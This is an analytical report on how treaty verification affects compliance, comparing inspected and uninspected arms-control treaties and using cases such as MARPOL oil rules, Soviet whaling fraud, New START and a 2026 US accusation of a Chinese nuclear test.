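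The two Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) violators that faced no inspectors, the Soviet Union and South Africa, took about 14 years to expose. That implies a 7% chance of detection each year, compared with 9% to 12% for violators that faced inspectors. Seven cases are too few to establish such a small difference, but they do suggest that routine visits to declared sites do little to reveal undeclared ones. The visits may still force a cheat to build a separate, more expensive secret programme, but discovery delays don't measure that effect.

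A change of government often exposed more than the inspectors had. The firmest evidence against Assad and Gaddafi over their chemical arsenals came from the governments that replaced them, and Russia admitted to the Soviet biological weapons program after the Soviet Union fell. Romania's nuclear breach emerged in 1992, when the government that followed Nicolae Ceaușescu's reported that his scientists had secretly separated plutonium. Any count that requires proof therefore probably underrepresents violations by governments still in power, whether or not the treaty has inspectors.

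### The rates side by side

The table below follows the same rules as the BWC counts. The low count includes only cases supported by confessions, documents or inspectors' findings. The middle count adds firm American findings, and the high count adds weaker concerns and disputed cases.

| Count | BWC, no inspectors | CWC, inspectors | NPT non-nuclear members, inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, at any time | 1.6% (3 of 189) | 1.0% (2 of 193) | 3.2% (6 of 186) |
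| Middle, at any time | 2.6% (5 of 189) | 3.1% (6 of 193) | 3.2% (6 of 186) |
| High, at any time | 4.2% (8 of 189) | 4.1% (8 of 193) | 4.8% (9 of 186) |
| Middle, in 2024 | 1.1% (2 of 189) | 2.6% (5 of 193) | 1.6% (3 of 186) |

The low count for the CWC consists of Syria and Libya. The middle count adds Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Sudan. The United States announced in May 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. The figure for 2024 excludes Libya and includes Myanmar on the assumption that the American finding against it for 2021 still stood.

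The high count for the CWC also includes Albania and China. Albania's forgotten mustard agent fits what Ifft calls a technical or unintentional violation, so it shouldn't count as much as Syria's bombs. The American case against China has weakened. In 2003 the United States alleged an "advanced" research programme, but by 2024, after more than 500 OPCW inspections in China, it said only that it could not certify Chinese compliance. Inspections may have helped clear up a mistaken suspicion, or American officials may have had no new evidence.

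The six NPT violators are the states that the IAEA's board has found in breach of safeguards: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The last row counts North Korea, Iran and Syria, and its denominator includes North Korea even though it announced its withdrawal in 2003. The high count adds South Korea and Egypt, which failed to report some nuclear work but were not formally found in breach, and Myanmar, where the United States has unresolved concerns. The high count excludes Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, which had not brought a safeguards agreement into force by 2024. Including that paperwork failure would raise the rate to 6.5%.

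The BWC has existed for almost twice as long as the CWC, so its members have had more time to cheat. Counting party-years (one state bound for one year) corrects for this. CWC members had roughly 4,800 party-years by the end of 2024. On the low count, they were in breach for about 19 of those, or 0.4%, compared with 0.5% for the BWC. On the middle count, they were in breach for about 84, or 1.7%, compared with 1.6% for the BWC. The middle count treats Russia and Iran as in breach since they joined the CWC in 1997, because the American findings against both include incomplete declarations.

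These recorded rates are too close to show whether inspected treaties do better or worse. Adding or removing two violators would reverse several comparisons. The lists are also still changing, and OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed concern about a growing number of alleged chemical attacks.

The true violation rates under the two treaties probably differ more than the recorded ones. Three of the six states in the CWC's middle count (Syria, Russia and Sudan) are accused of using chemical weapons on people, and the victims could report the attacks. The BWC violators mostly worked in secret, so outsiders probably miss a larger share of them. This difference in detection comes largely from victims' reports, so it does not show that inspectors improved compliance.

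Under the INF Treaty, the two parties spent 26 party-years under inspection without an established breach. In the 36 party-years after inspections ended, Russia was in breach for about 11, or 31%, counting from its first flight tests in 2008. One government's decision accounts for that entire difference, so it is much weaker evidence about the effect of inspection than the percentages make it seem.

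## How inspection changes the decision to cheat

Recorded violation rates are so similar for treaties with and without inspectors that we cannot tell from them whether inspection deters cheating. It is easier to analyse the decision to cheat directly, by asking what a government would gain, what it would lose if caught, and how much the prospect of detection would affect its choice. A few agreements have also operated with both weak and strong checks, and comparing the two is about as close to an experiment as treaties allow.

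### When cheating pays

Suppose that, compared with complying, a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if others catch it. If the detection probability is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. Cheating therefore pays when

d < G / (G + L)

If G is 1 and a cheater who is caught loses 4, a 20% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat. If the cheater loses only 0.25, the chance has to be 80%. A treaty can therefore make up for patchy inspection with severe consequences, or the reverse. In *Oil Spills*, Cohen describes the same choice for agencies that police ships, between raising the penalty for dumping oil and watching more closely.

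The government's decision depends on what it believes d to be. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating if the government overestimates them, but even excellent inspectors won't deter a government that is sure they won't find what it hides.

The chance of detection also grows the longer a violation lasts, so slow violations are easier to deter than quick ones. The yearly chance of detection was about 7% for the two biological weapons programmes that faced no inspectors, and roughly 10% for secret work in inspected countries. The table shows how large L must be to deter a government that gains nothing until it finishes the work.

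| Time needed to finish | Loss needed if yearly detection is 7% | Loss needed if yearly detection is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 times the gain | 9 times the gain |
| 5 years | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |

On these figures, inspection reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating by a third or more. But both detection rates come only from governments that cheated, so they may understate how likely detection seemed to any government that inspectors deterred.

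For most governments, G is probably zero or negative, so inspection can only change the behavior of the minority that would otherwise want to cheat.

### After detection, what?

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that catching a violator achieves little unless somebody then acts. His question was about L in the formula. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Syria's chemical attacks continued even after international investigators had publicly blamed its government.

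The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 had the same weakness. It limited the size of warships but provided no inspectors. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, list some of the results. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers each displaced about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom they cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that American domestic politics prevented an effective response to those that officials knew about or suspected.

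Governments may not be able to raise L very much. Chayes (2006) points out in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that sanctions on Iraq hurt the population without clearly changing Saddam Hussein's policies. Even sanctions that every country has agreed to tend to be evaded and are hard to keep up for years. Invasion is a more frightening threat, but no government can invade often, and fear of invasion may push a state to seek secret weapons for protection.

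A written promise can raise L even if nobody inspects. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They argue that without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have led the United States to build its own or take some other military step. With the treaty in force, the same system would have provoked a much broader hostile reaction and damaged relations for years.

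A country caught cheating has also wasted what it spent on the secret programme. Suppose a programme costs 0.25 and would be worth 1.25 if it stayed hidden. The net gain is 1, and the loss on discovery is 0.25 if other countries only cancel out the advantage. Without any further punishment, deterrence then requires an 80% chance of detection. Few treaties are likely to meet that standard for undeclared sites.

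### The inspection game

The calculation so far treats d as fixed, but inspectors decide how hard to look, and they look harder when they expect cheating. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed an early version for arms control in 1962.

In a simple model, a state decides whether to cheat and an inspector decides whether to visit, without either knowing the other's choice. A visit costs the inspector c and always exposes cheating. Cheating does damage D to the inspector's side if it goes undetected, and a smaller amount, K, if it is discovered, because that side can then react.

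| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| State cheats | State loses L; inspector loses c + K | State gains G; inspector loses D |
| State complies | State gets 0; inspector loses c | Both get 0 |

As long as a visit costs less than the damage it would prevent, neither the inspector nor the state can settle on a predictable choice. If the inspector always came, the state would comply and the visits would waste money. If the inspector then stopped coming, the state would cheat, and visits would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

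For the state to be indifferent, the inspector must visit with probability G/(G + L), the same threshold as before. For the inspector to be indifferent, a visit must cost as much on average as staying away. If v is the probability that the state cheats, a visit costs c + vK and staying away costs vD. Setting these equal gives

v = c / (D − K)

This violation rate, v, depends only on what a visit costs the inspector and how much damage early discovery prevents, not on the state's own gain and loss. If the state cheated more often than v, the expected benefit of a visit would exceed its cost, and the inspector would always visit. If it cheated less often, the inspector would never visit.

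If c = 1, D = 25 and K = 5, the violation rate is 5%. Raising L from 4 to 9 (with G still at 1) lets the inspector cut visits from 20% of the time to 10%, but the state still cheats 5% of the time. Halving the cost of a visit halves the violation rate to 2.5%. Iklé's problem also reappears. If governments hardly react to a discovery, so that K is 20 instead of 5, inspectors have less reason to look and the violation rate rises to 20%.

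Real visits miss some cheating. If each one detects cheating only half the time, the violation rate in the first example doubles to 10%, and the inspector has to visit twice as often to keep the state indifferent. But if deterrence requires an 80% chance of detection, even constant visits of this quality will not stop the state from cheating.

The odd result about penalties depends on the inspector being free to cut back on visits. Many treaties fix the number or frequency of visits in advance. An inspector who could commit to visiting at a rate slightly above G/(G + L) would deter the state completely, and a heavier penalty would lower the rate required.

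Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are closer to the model, since a party chooses whether to request one. No party has ever done so, partly because accusing another government has drawbacks for the accuser. In the model, when c is larger than D − K, nobody inspects and the state always cheats. Most CWC members still comply, presumably because they have nothing to gain from cheating, so the model's violation rate applies only to states that are tempted to cheat.

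### Do states usually cheat on purpose?

All of this assumes that violations are deliberate, but Chayes and Chayes think they usually aren't. In their account, which scholars call the management view, states tend to comply because officials follow established rules by habit, because governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and because they feel obliged to keep their word. When states fall short, the usual causes are unclear treaty language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that the government could not control. Their remedies are technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each party is doing.

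Its supporters also think that punishment often backfires. Answering a violation with another violation can harm innocent parties, and a government that retaliates over a minor breach may lose a partner it needs later. Chayes and Chayes argue that nobody could measure the overall level of compliance, and they do not claim to have proved that it is generally high. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

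Many cases in this report fit the management view well, including Albania's forgotten mustard agent and the Kyrgyz Republic's missing military data. The Soviet biological weapons programme and Assad's hidden bombs do not. The view could easily be right about most breaches but wrong about nearly all of the dangerous ones.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but they suggest that governments may comply so reliably because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. In their analogy, a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

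One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the early nuclear agreements were shallow. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40% by 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) similarly notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. Good compliance with such agreements is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a more demanding one.

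On this view, deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they leave more to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a while. A two-period suspension is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even a permanent suspension can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and 5% interest rate, but for a treaty to hold, a cheat must always lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain by cheating.

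Trade policy offers some evidence for this. Under the old world trade rules, an accused government could block a ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues add that many of the earlier breaches were deliberate favours to domestic producers, such as American limits on sugar imports and European payments to oilseed producers. Both the United States and the European Community had the capacity to comply.

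The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is harder for them to explain, because it eliminated whole classes of missile but had no formal penalties for cheating. They reply that it may have been shallower than it looked, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and its successor would not have wanted the same forces. That may be right, but they could say the same of almost any deep treaty that survived without enforcement, because a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

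Even so, the argument about depth is a good reason to discount high compliance rates when a new agreement would require burdensome changes. The management view still helps predict late reports and incomplete paperwork. Isolating the effect of checks requires cases where the rules stayed roughly the same but the checks differed.

### Oil tankers and two kinds of rule

Oil tankers come close to providing such a case. After unloading, a tanker used to fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. The crew then pumped the oily water into the sea. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, took effect in 1983. It both limits how much oil a ship may discharge and requires many tankers to carry equipment that prevents the problem. Large new tankers must have separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the oil, and a system that cleans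 the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compares the two approaches and explains how each rule works.

| Rule | What it requires | How others detect a breach | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal discharge limit | No visible oil within 50 miles of land | Aircraft and naval patrols | The state that detects it |
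| Open-sea discharge limit | At most 60 litres of oil per mile | Aircraft and naval patrols | The state where the ship is registered |
| Whole-voyage discharge limit | At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity | Port inspectors find tanks that are suspiciously clean | Either of these states |
| Equipment rule | Separate ballast tanks, crude oil washing, or both, depending on the ship's age | Inspection in any port or during construction | The detecting state, which can also detain the ship |

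The whole-voyage limit allowed the crew of an average tanker to discharge only about 7 of the roughly 400 tons of oil that would cling to its tanks.

By the early 1990s, nearly all tankers had the required equipment, but illegal discharges remained common. On cost alone, one would expect shipowners to do the opposite, evading the equipment rule and obeying the discharge limits. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil.

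The difference in enforcement is a likely reason. The state of registration was responsible for many discharge cases, and some states compete for registrations by being lenient. Szepes's *MARPOL 73/78* cites a Dutch study of violations in the North Sea that other countries had reported to the states of registration. Those states properly investigated 17% of the reports, and only 6% of all reports led to a conviction and a fine, usually a small one. If patrols spotted one illegal discharge in ten, which is only a guess, the chance of a fine would be 0.6%. The fine would have to be about 166 times the captain's gain to deter the discharge.

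Countries whose ports the ships visited could also prosecute some offences committed at sea, but they seldom did. Another Dutch study found that port states handled only 238 of the 1,335 violations that port authorities reported over seven years. Szepes explains that a prosecuting state must pay for the case and may lose business if its port gets a reputation for strictness. The inspection game predicts this kind of problem, because violations persist when inspection is expensive for the inspector and mostly benefits others.

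An owner could hardly hide missing ballast tanks, by contrast, and a detained ship earns nothing. Both d and L were high.

The comparison is strong because it covers the same ships in the same years, so differences between countries or decades cannot explain the gap. But the equipment rule changed the incentive to cheat as well as the chance of detection, because separate tanks remove most of the oily ballast water. Independent shipowners had little reason to conserve oil, since any they saved often belonged to the cargo's owner. Leadership had also passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about pollution and had more power to pressure others (Mitchell 1993, *Intentional Oil Pollution*).

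Total oil pollution from ships fell from an estimated 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to 450,000 tons by 2007, according to Szepes. That drop reflects all of these changes together. It also involves private companies that governments police, and a government deciding whether to build a secret weapon has far more at stake than a shipowner.

### Soviet whaling before and after observers

The International Whaling Commission set catch limits and protected some species, but for decades it relied on each country to report its own catch. From 1948 the Soviet government ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling and sent the commission false figures. Soviet officials kept the true figures for their own use, so researchers can now compare the two.

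| Ocean | Whales reported | Whales killed, at least | Share unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, over 40 years | 185,778 | 338,336 | 45% |
| North Pacific, 1948–79 | 169,638 | 190,183 | 11% |

The Antarctic figures come from *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, which estimates that the Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales illegally worldwide. The North Pacific figures come from a later correction, *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*.

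Soviet ships carried inspectors for most of this period, but the inspectors were also Soviet. They mostly helped the crews meet production targets and ignored illegal catches.

The Soviet Union delayed an international observer scheme for years. The scheme began in 1972 and put foreign observers on the factory ships that processed the whales. The totals above include years before and after 1972, so they can't show how much difference the observers made. Better evidence comes from the Japanese fleet, which hunted sperm whales in the same waters. The commission banned killing sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. According to *What's the catch?*, Japan reported that 97.3% of the 1,568 females it killed in the North Pacific in 1968–69 were long enough. In the true Soviet records, only 6.6% of 12,578 females were.

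If the Soviet share also held for the Japanese catch, only about 100 of those 1,568 whales were legal, and Japanese crews had exaggerated the lengths of the rest. After observers arrived in 1972, the share of legal-sized females in the Japanese figures fell markedly. The official statistics therefore made compliance appear to get worse just as cheating became harder.

The illegal whaling continued despite observers. Soviet and Japanese observers monitored each other's fleets, and each side had reasons to overlook what the other was doing. In 1972, a Soviet fleet killed blue whales in the North Pacific, although the commission had completely protected the species.

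Illegal catches would probably have fallen somewhat even without observers. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* reports that by 1972 whalers had already severely damaged the humpback and other populations, which left fewer whales to take illegally. Around the same time, the commission was tightening its limits and public opposition to whaling was growing. The sudden change in the Japanese length records is harder to explain this way, because scarcity does not make crews measure whales more honestly.

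The case counts against the management view. Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with its quotas, and that whale populations crashed because the quotas were too high. That same year, the Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov revealed the Soviet fraud, according to the Vashon Beachcomber, a local American newspaper. Chayes and Chayes had accepted a false official record, as almost anyone would have. The Soviets kept two sets of books, so neither confusion about the rules nor a lack of administrative capacity can explain the violations.

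### New START with and without inspections

New START is the most recent of the three comparisons and the only one that involves nuclear weapons. From February 2018, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them.

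| Period | Checks in use | Compliance with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to March 2020 | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | Both sides met the limits by the 2018 deadline |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Data exchanges, satellites | Both sides reported numbers within the limits |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | Mainly satellites and other national technical means | The United States said in 2025 that it was within the limits; Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit |

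In August 2022 Russia refused an American request to restart inspections under New START. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect its limits. The United States then stopped sending its own data and notifications. The U.S. State Department reported in 2025 that the United States had kept to the limits and had offered to resume what it had stopped if Russia returned to compliance. Both countries continued to announce missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement.

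Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. American officials later said they could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024, and that it might have gone over by a small number for part of the year. Nobody has publicly shown a large Russian build-up before the treaty expired in February 2026.

This may mean that inspectors made little difference to compliance with the limits, but there are other possible explanations. Each country had spare warheads that it could have loaded onto existing missiles, so an obvious Russian breach might have led to a quick American response. Even with a modest d, that threat may have made L large enough to deter cheating. Three years is also a short time to expand a missile force, and both militaries were already busy replacing old weapons. However, a small excess of warheads was much harder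 to confirm without inspectors, so compliance may have been worse than it appears.

The political setting changed more than the inspections did. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States armed Ukraine and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia. Putin cited American support for Ukraine when he suspended the treaty. If Russia did exceed the limit, the war could have caused both the breach and the end of the checks, with neither causing the other.

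Russia's clearest violations of New START were its refusals to admit inspectors or send data. A treaty without verification has no such rules to break, so inspected treaties can accumulate more recorded violations even when their parties respect weapons limits as well as parties to uninspected treaties do. If we count the two kinds of breach separately, New START has one confirmed violator of its inspection rules and no confirmed violator of its weapons limits.

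## Satellites and sensors compared with on-site inspection

How much a treaty needs inspectors depends largely on what it limits. After the New START inspections stopped, American officials could still count Russian missile silos from space, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so they could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit.

### What each method can show

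Satellites are best at counting large, fixed objects that look unlike anything else. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare a missile silo, which is easy to recognise from above, with a fermenter, which may hold beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Data centres fall in between, because the building is easy to see but the work inside it is hidden.

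Other remote sensors record events. Seismic stations pick up explosions, air samplers collect gases and radioactive particles, and radars follow missile test flights.

| What a party wants to know | Remote tools | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| How many missile silos the other side has | Reliable | Add little |
| How many warheads are on a missile | Flight tests suggest how many it can carry, not how many are loaded | Can look |
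| How many spare missiles are in storage | Poor | Can count them at declared sites |
| What a factory makes | Clues from its size, traffic and emissions | Can measure and take samples |
| Whether an underground explosion was nuclear | Good above a certain size | Can search the spot for radioactive gas |
| Whether a secret site exists | Possible if it is large or emits something | Usually need a tip |

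The big advantage of remote tools is that they can monitor places a government has not declared. Inspectors are usually confined to declared sites, and most of the violations they missed took place elsewhere.

### How treaties protect remote monitoring

The two SALT I agreements of 1972 set the pattern by letting each side verify compliance with its own technical means, provided it respected international law. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, for example by blinding a satellite, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

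Later treaties required countries to actively help the other side monitor them. Missiles radio performance data to the ground during test flights, and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, banned nearly all encryption of those signals. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of the garages at a base for mobile long-range missiles. Soviet crews then had six hours to roll the missiles into the open, where satellites could photograph them.

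### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and they might also use the visits to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

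Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismology could not have settled the matter, because no instrument could determine what chance of reaching a secret test site was high enough for either government. As a rough illustration, suppose the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors picked which ones to visit at random. Three visits would have a 20% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 42% chance. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors, which would improve both figures.

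The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where remote sensors worked well. It did not ban underground tests, which the Soviet Union continued until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear violation of any test-ban treaty. The United States did accuse the Soviet Union, in its compliance reports, of letting radioactive debris from underground tests drift abroad, which the 1963 treaty forbids. Even if we set those leaks aside, the good record owes a lot to a selection effect, because the negotiators left out a ban on underground tests, which would have been the hardest rule to verify.

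### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences shows how to write a rule that satellites can check. It barred each side from defending its whole territory. Such a defence would need large radars to guide its interceptors, but similar radars can give early warning of an attack, which the treaty allowed. Because a photograph cannot show what a radar is for, the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

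In the early 1980s, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which would have been legal, and suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" that included Krasnoyarsk.

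The United States raised the radar with Soviet officials in 1983 and made the accusation public in 1984. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site. They largely agreed that the radar could not guide interceptors, but they doubted that it could track objects in space well, which weakened the Soviet excuse. The visit added little to the US charge, which rested on the radar's position and direction.

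Soviet officials complained in return about new American radars in Greenland and Britain, and Podvig and Woolf think they had some technical grounds. The dispute ended for political reasons. American officials reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the Soviet radar stood, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

### Disputed yields under the Threshold Test Ban

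The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Verifying it meant measuring the size of explosions from thousands of kilometres away, which is much harder than detecting them. The treaty was stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to the Arms Control Wonk post *The return of nuclear testing?*

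Seismologists work out an explosion's yield from the magnitude of the tremor, but the same explosion produces a bigger tremor in some kinds of rock. Commonly used formulas for magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons are

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore register a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, about three times the limit.

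The Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were likely violations. American analysts corrected for the difference in rock, but they disagreed about the size of the correction. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. That year each country used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. A 1990 protocol gave both sides the right to measure the largest tests on site, and the treaty took effect that December.

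A badly calibrated sensor can lead to an innocent party being accused, and correcting the calibration may require someone on site. Without this calibration, remote monitoring was likely to detect violations but also had a high rate of false accusations.

### CFC-11 in the air

Air sampling exposed a violation that nobody had been looking for. CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, as later strengthened, required all parties to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. The protocol has no inspectors, and governments report their own production.

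In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling too slowly. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Their measurements pointed to eastern Asia but could not locate the source more precisely. Within weeks, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

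Discovering the illegal CFC-11 production took five or six years, less than half as long as for the Soviet and South African biological weapons programmes. The evidence was also open to any scientist, unlike a classified satellite image. But the samplers could not identify a factory or show whether any official knew about it. They also measure only what escapes, and much of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for decades, so the illegal production was probably larger than the emissions.

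### Accusations of secret nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for both sensors and inspectors, but only the sensors are in operation. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, and nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Each of the three says it observes a voluntary moratorium on testing.

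On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of breaking its moratorium. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told diplomats in Geneva that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. He also repeated an older charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself, however briefly. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, uses this threshold to separate banned tests from permitted experiments.

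The same day, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. On 17 February an American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test and a magnitude of 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, but said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from the network's data alone.

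The recorded magnitude of 2.75 does not rule out the accusation. It corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT on the Semipalatinsk formula, which is only a rough guide for such a small event at a different site. In theory, decoupling can weaken a signal about seventyfold, so a hidden test of nearly 400 tonnes could have produced the same magnitude. A small earthquake or a mining blast might also have produced it.

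China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's rebuttal, which relied on Floyd's first statement. The rebuttal goes too far, because a network that cannot identify explosions this small cannot rule them out. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute, noted that no other government had confirmed the charge and that the dispute was hard to settle without on-site inspections. Under the counting rules used earlier for the biological and chemical weapons treaties, Russia and China would both be in the middle count, which includes firm American findings, but not in the low count.

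Neither side has changed its position since. Both governments still denied the charges in August (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in November that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing (Vedomosti, *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США*, 2026). That month about 250 experts from more than 60 countries met in Namibia to practise on-site inspections, which no government can yet request, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение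 к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

Better seismometers would help with the Chinese case but hardly at all with the Russian one, because a supercritical test may release too little energy to register at a distance. Kimball (2025) proposed that the five main nuclear powers discuss ways to reassure one another about such tests at their former test sites.

### What inspectors added under INF and START

The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and went on making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in closed canisters, so a satellite photograph of a canister leaving the factory was weak evidence of which missile it held. The treaty therefore allowed the United States to station inspectors at the gate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari)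 describes how about thirty Americans lived beside the plant for 13 years and watched the vehicles that came out. They could measure large loads and X-ray missile canisters, but they had no right to enter the factory. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for American missiles in the same way.

Inspectors also counted missiles in storage. American agencies' estimates of SS-20s had differed by hundreds, because satellites showed launchers much better than spare missiles. The Soviet Union declared about 650, and inspectors could compare that figure with what they found at the declared bases.

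START extended inspections to long-range missiles. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a particular missile carried no more than that number. New START counted the warheads actually loaded, which made it even more important for inspectors to look under the nose cone. DiNanno, who was otherwise largely critical of New START, acknowledged that its inspections and data exchanges had provided some verification.

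Baker finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control, including those for the INF and START treaties, have had no known major failure. That record includes the detection of Russia's 9M729 missile by American intelligence rather than by inspectors.

### Which treaties use which method

In April 2026, two teams used the Uppsala treaty data to analyse 99 verification mechanisms agreed between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorted the mechanisms by who does the checking.

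| Who checks | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 of 61 (5%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

Mutual inspection is easy enough between two countries but not among 190. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors add that an international body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

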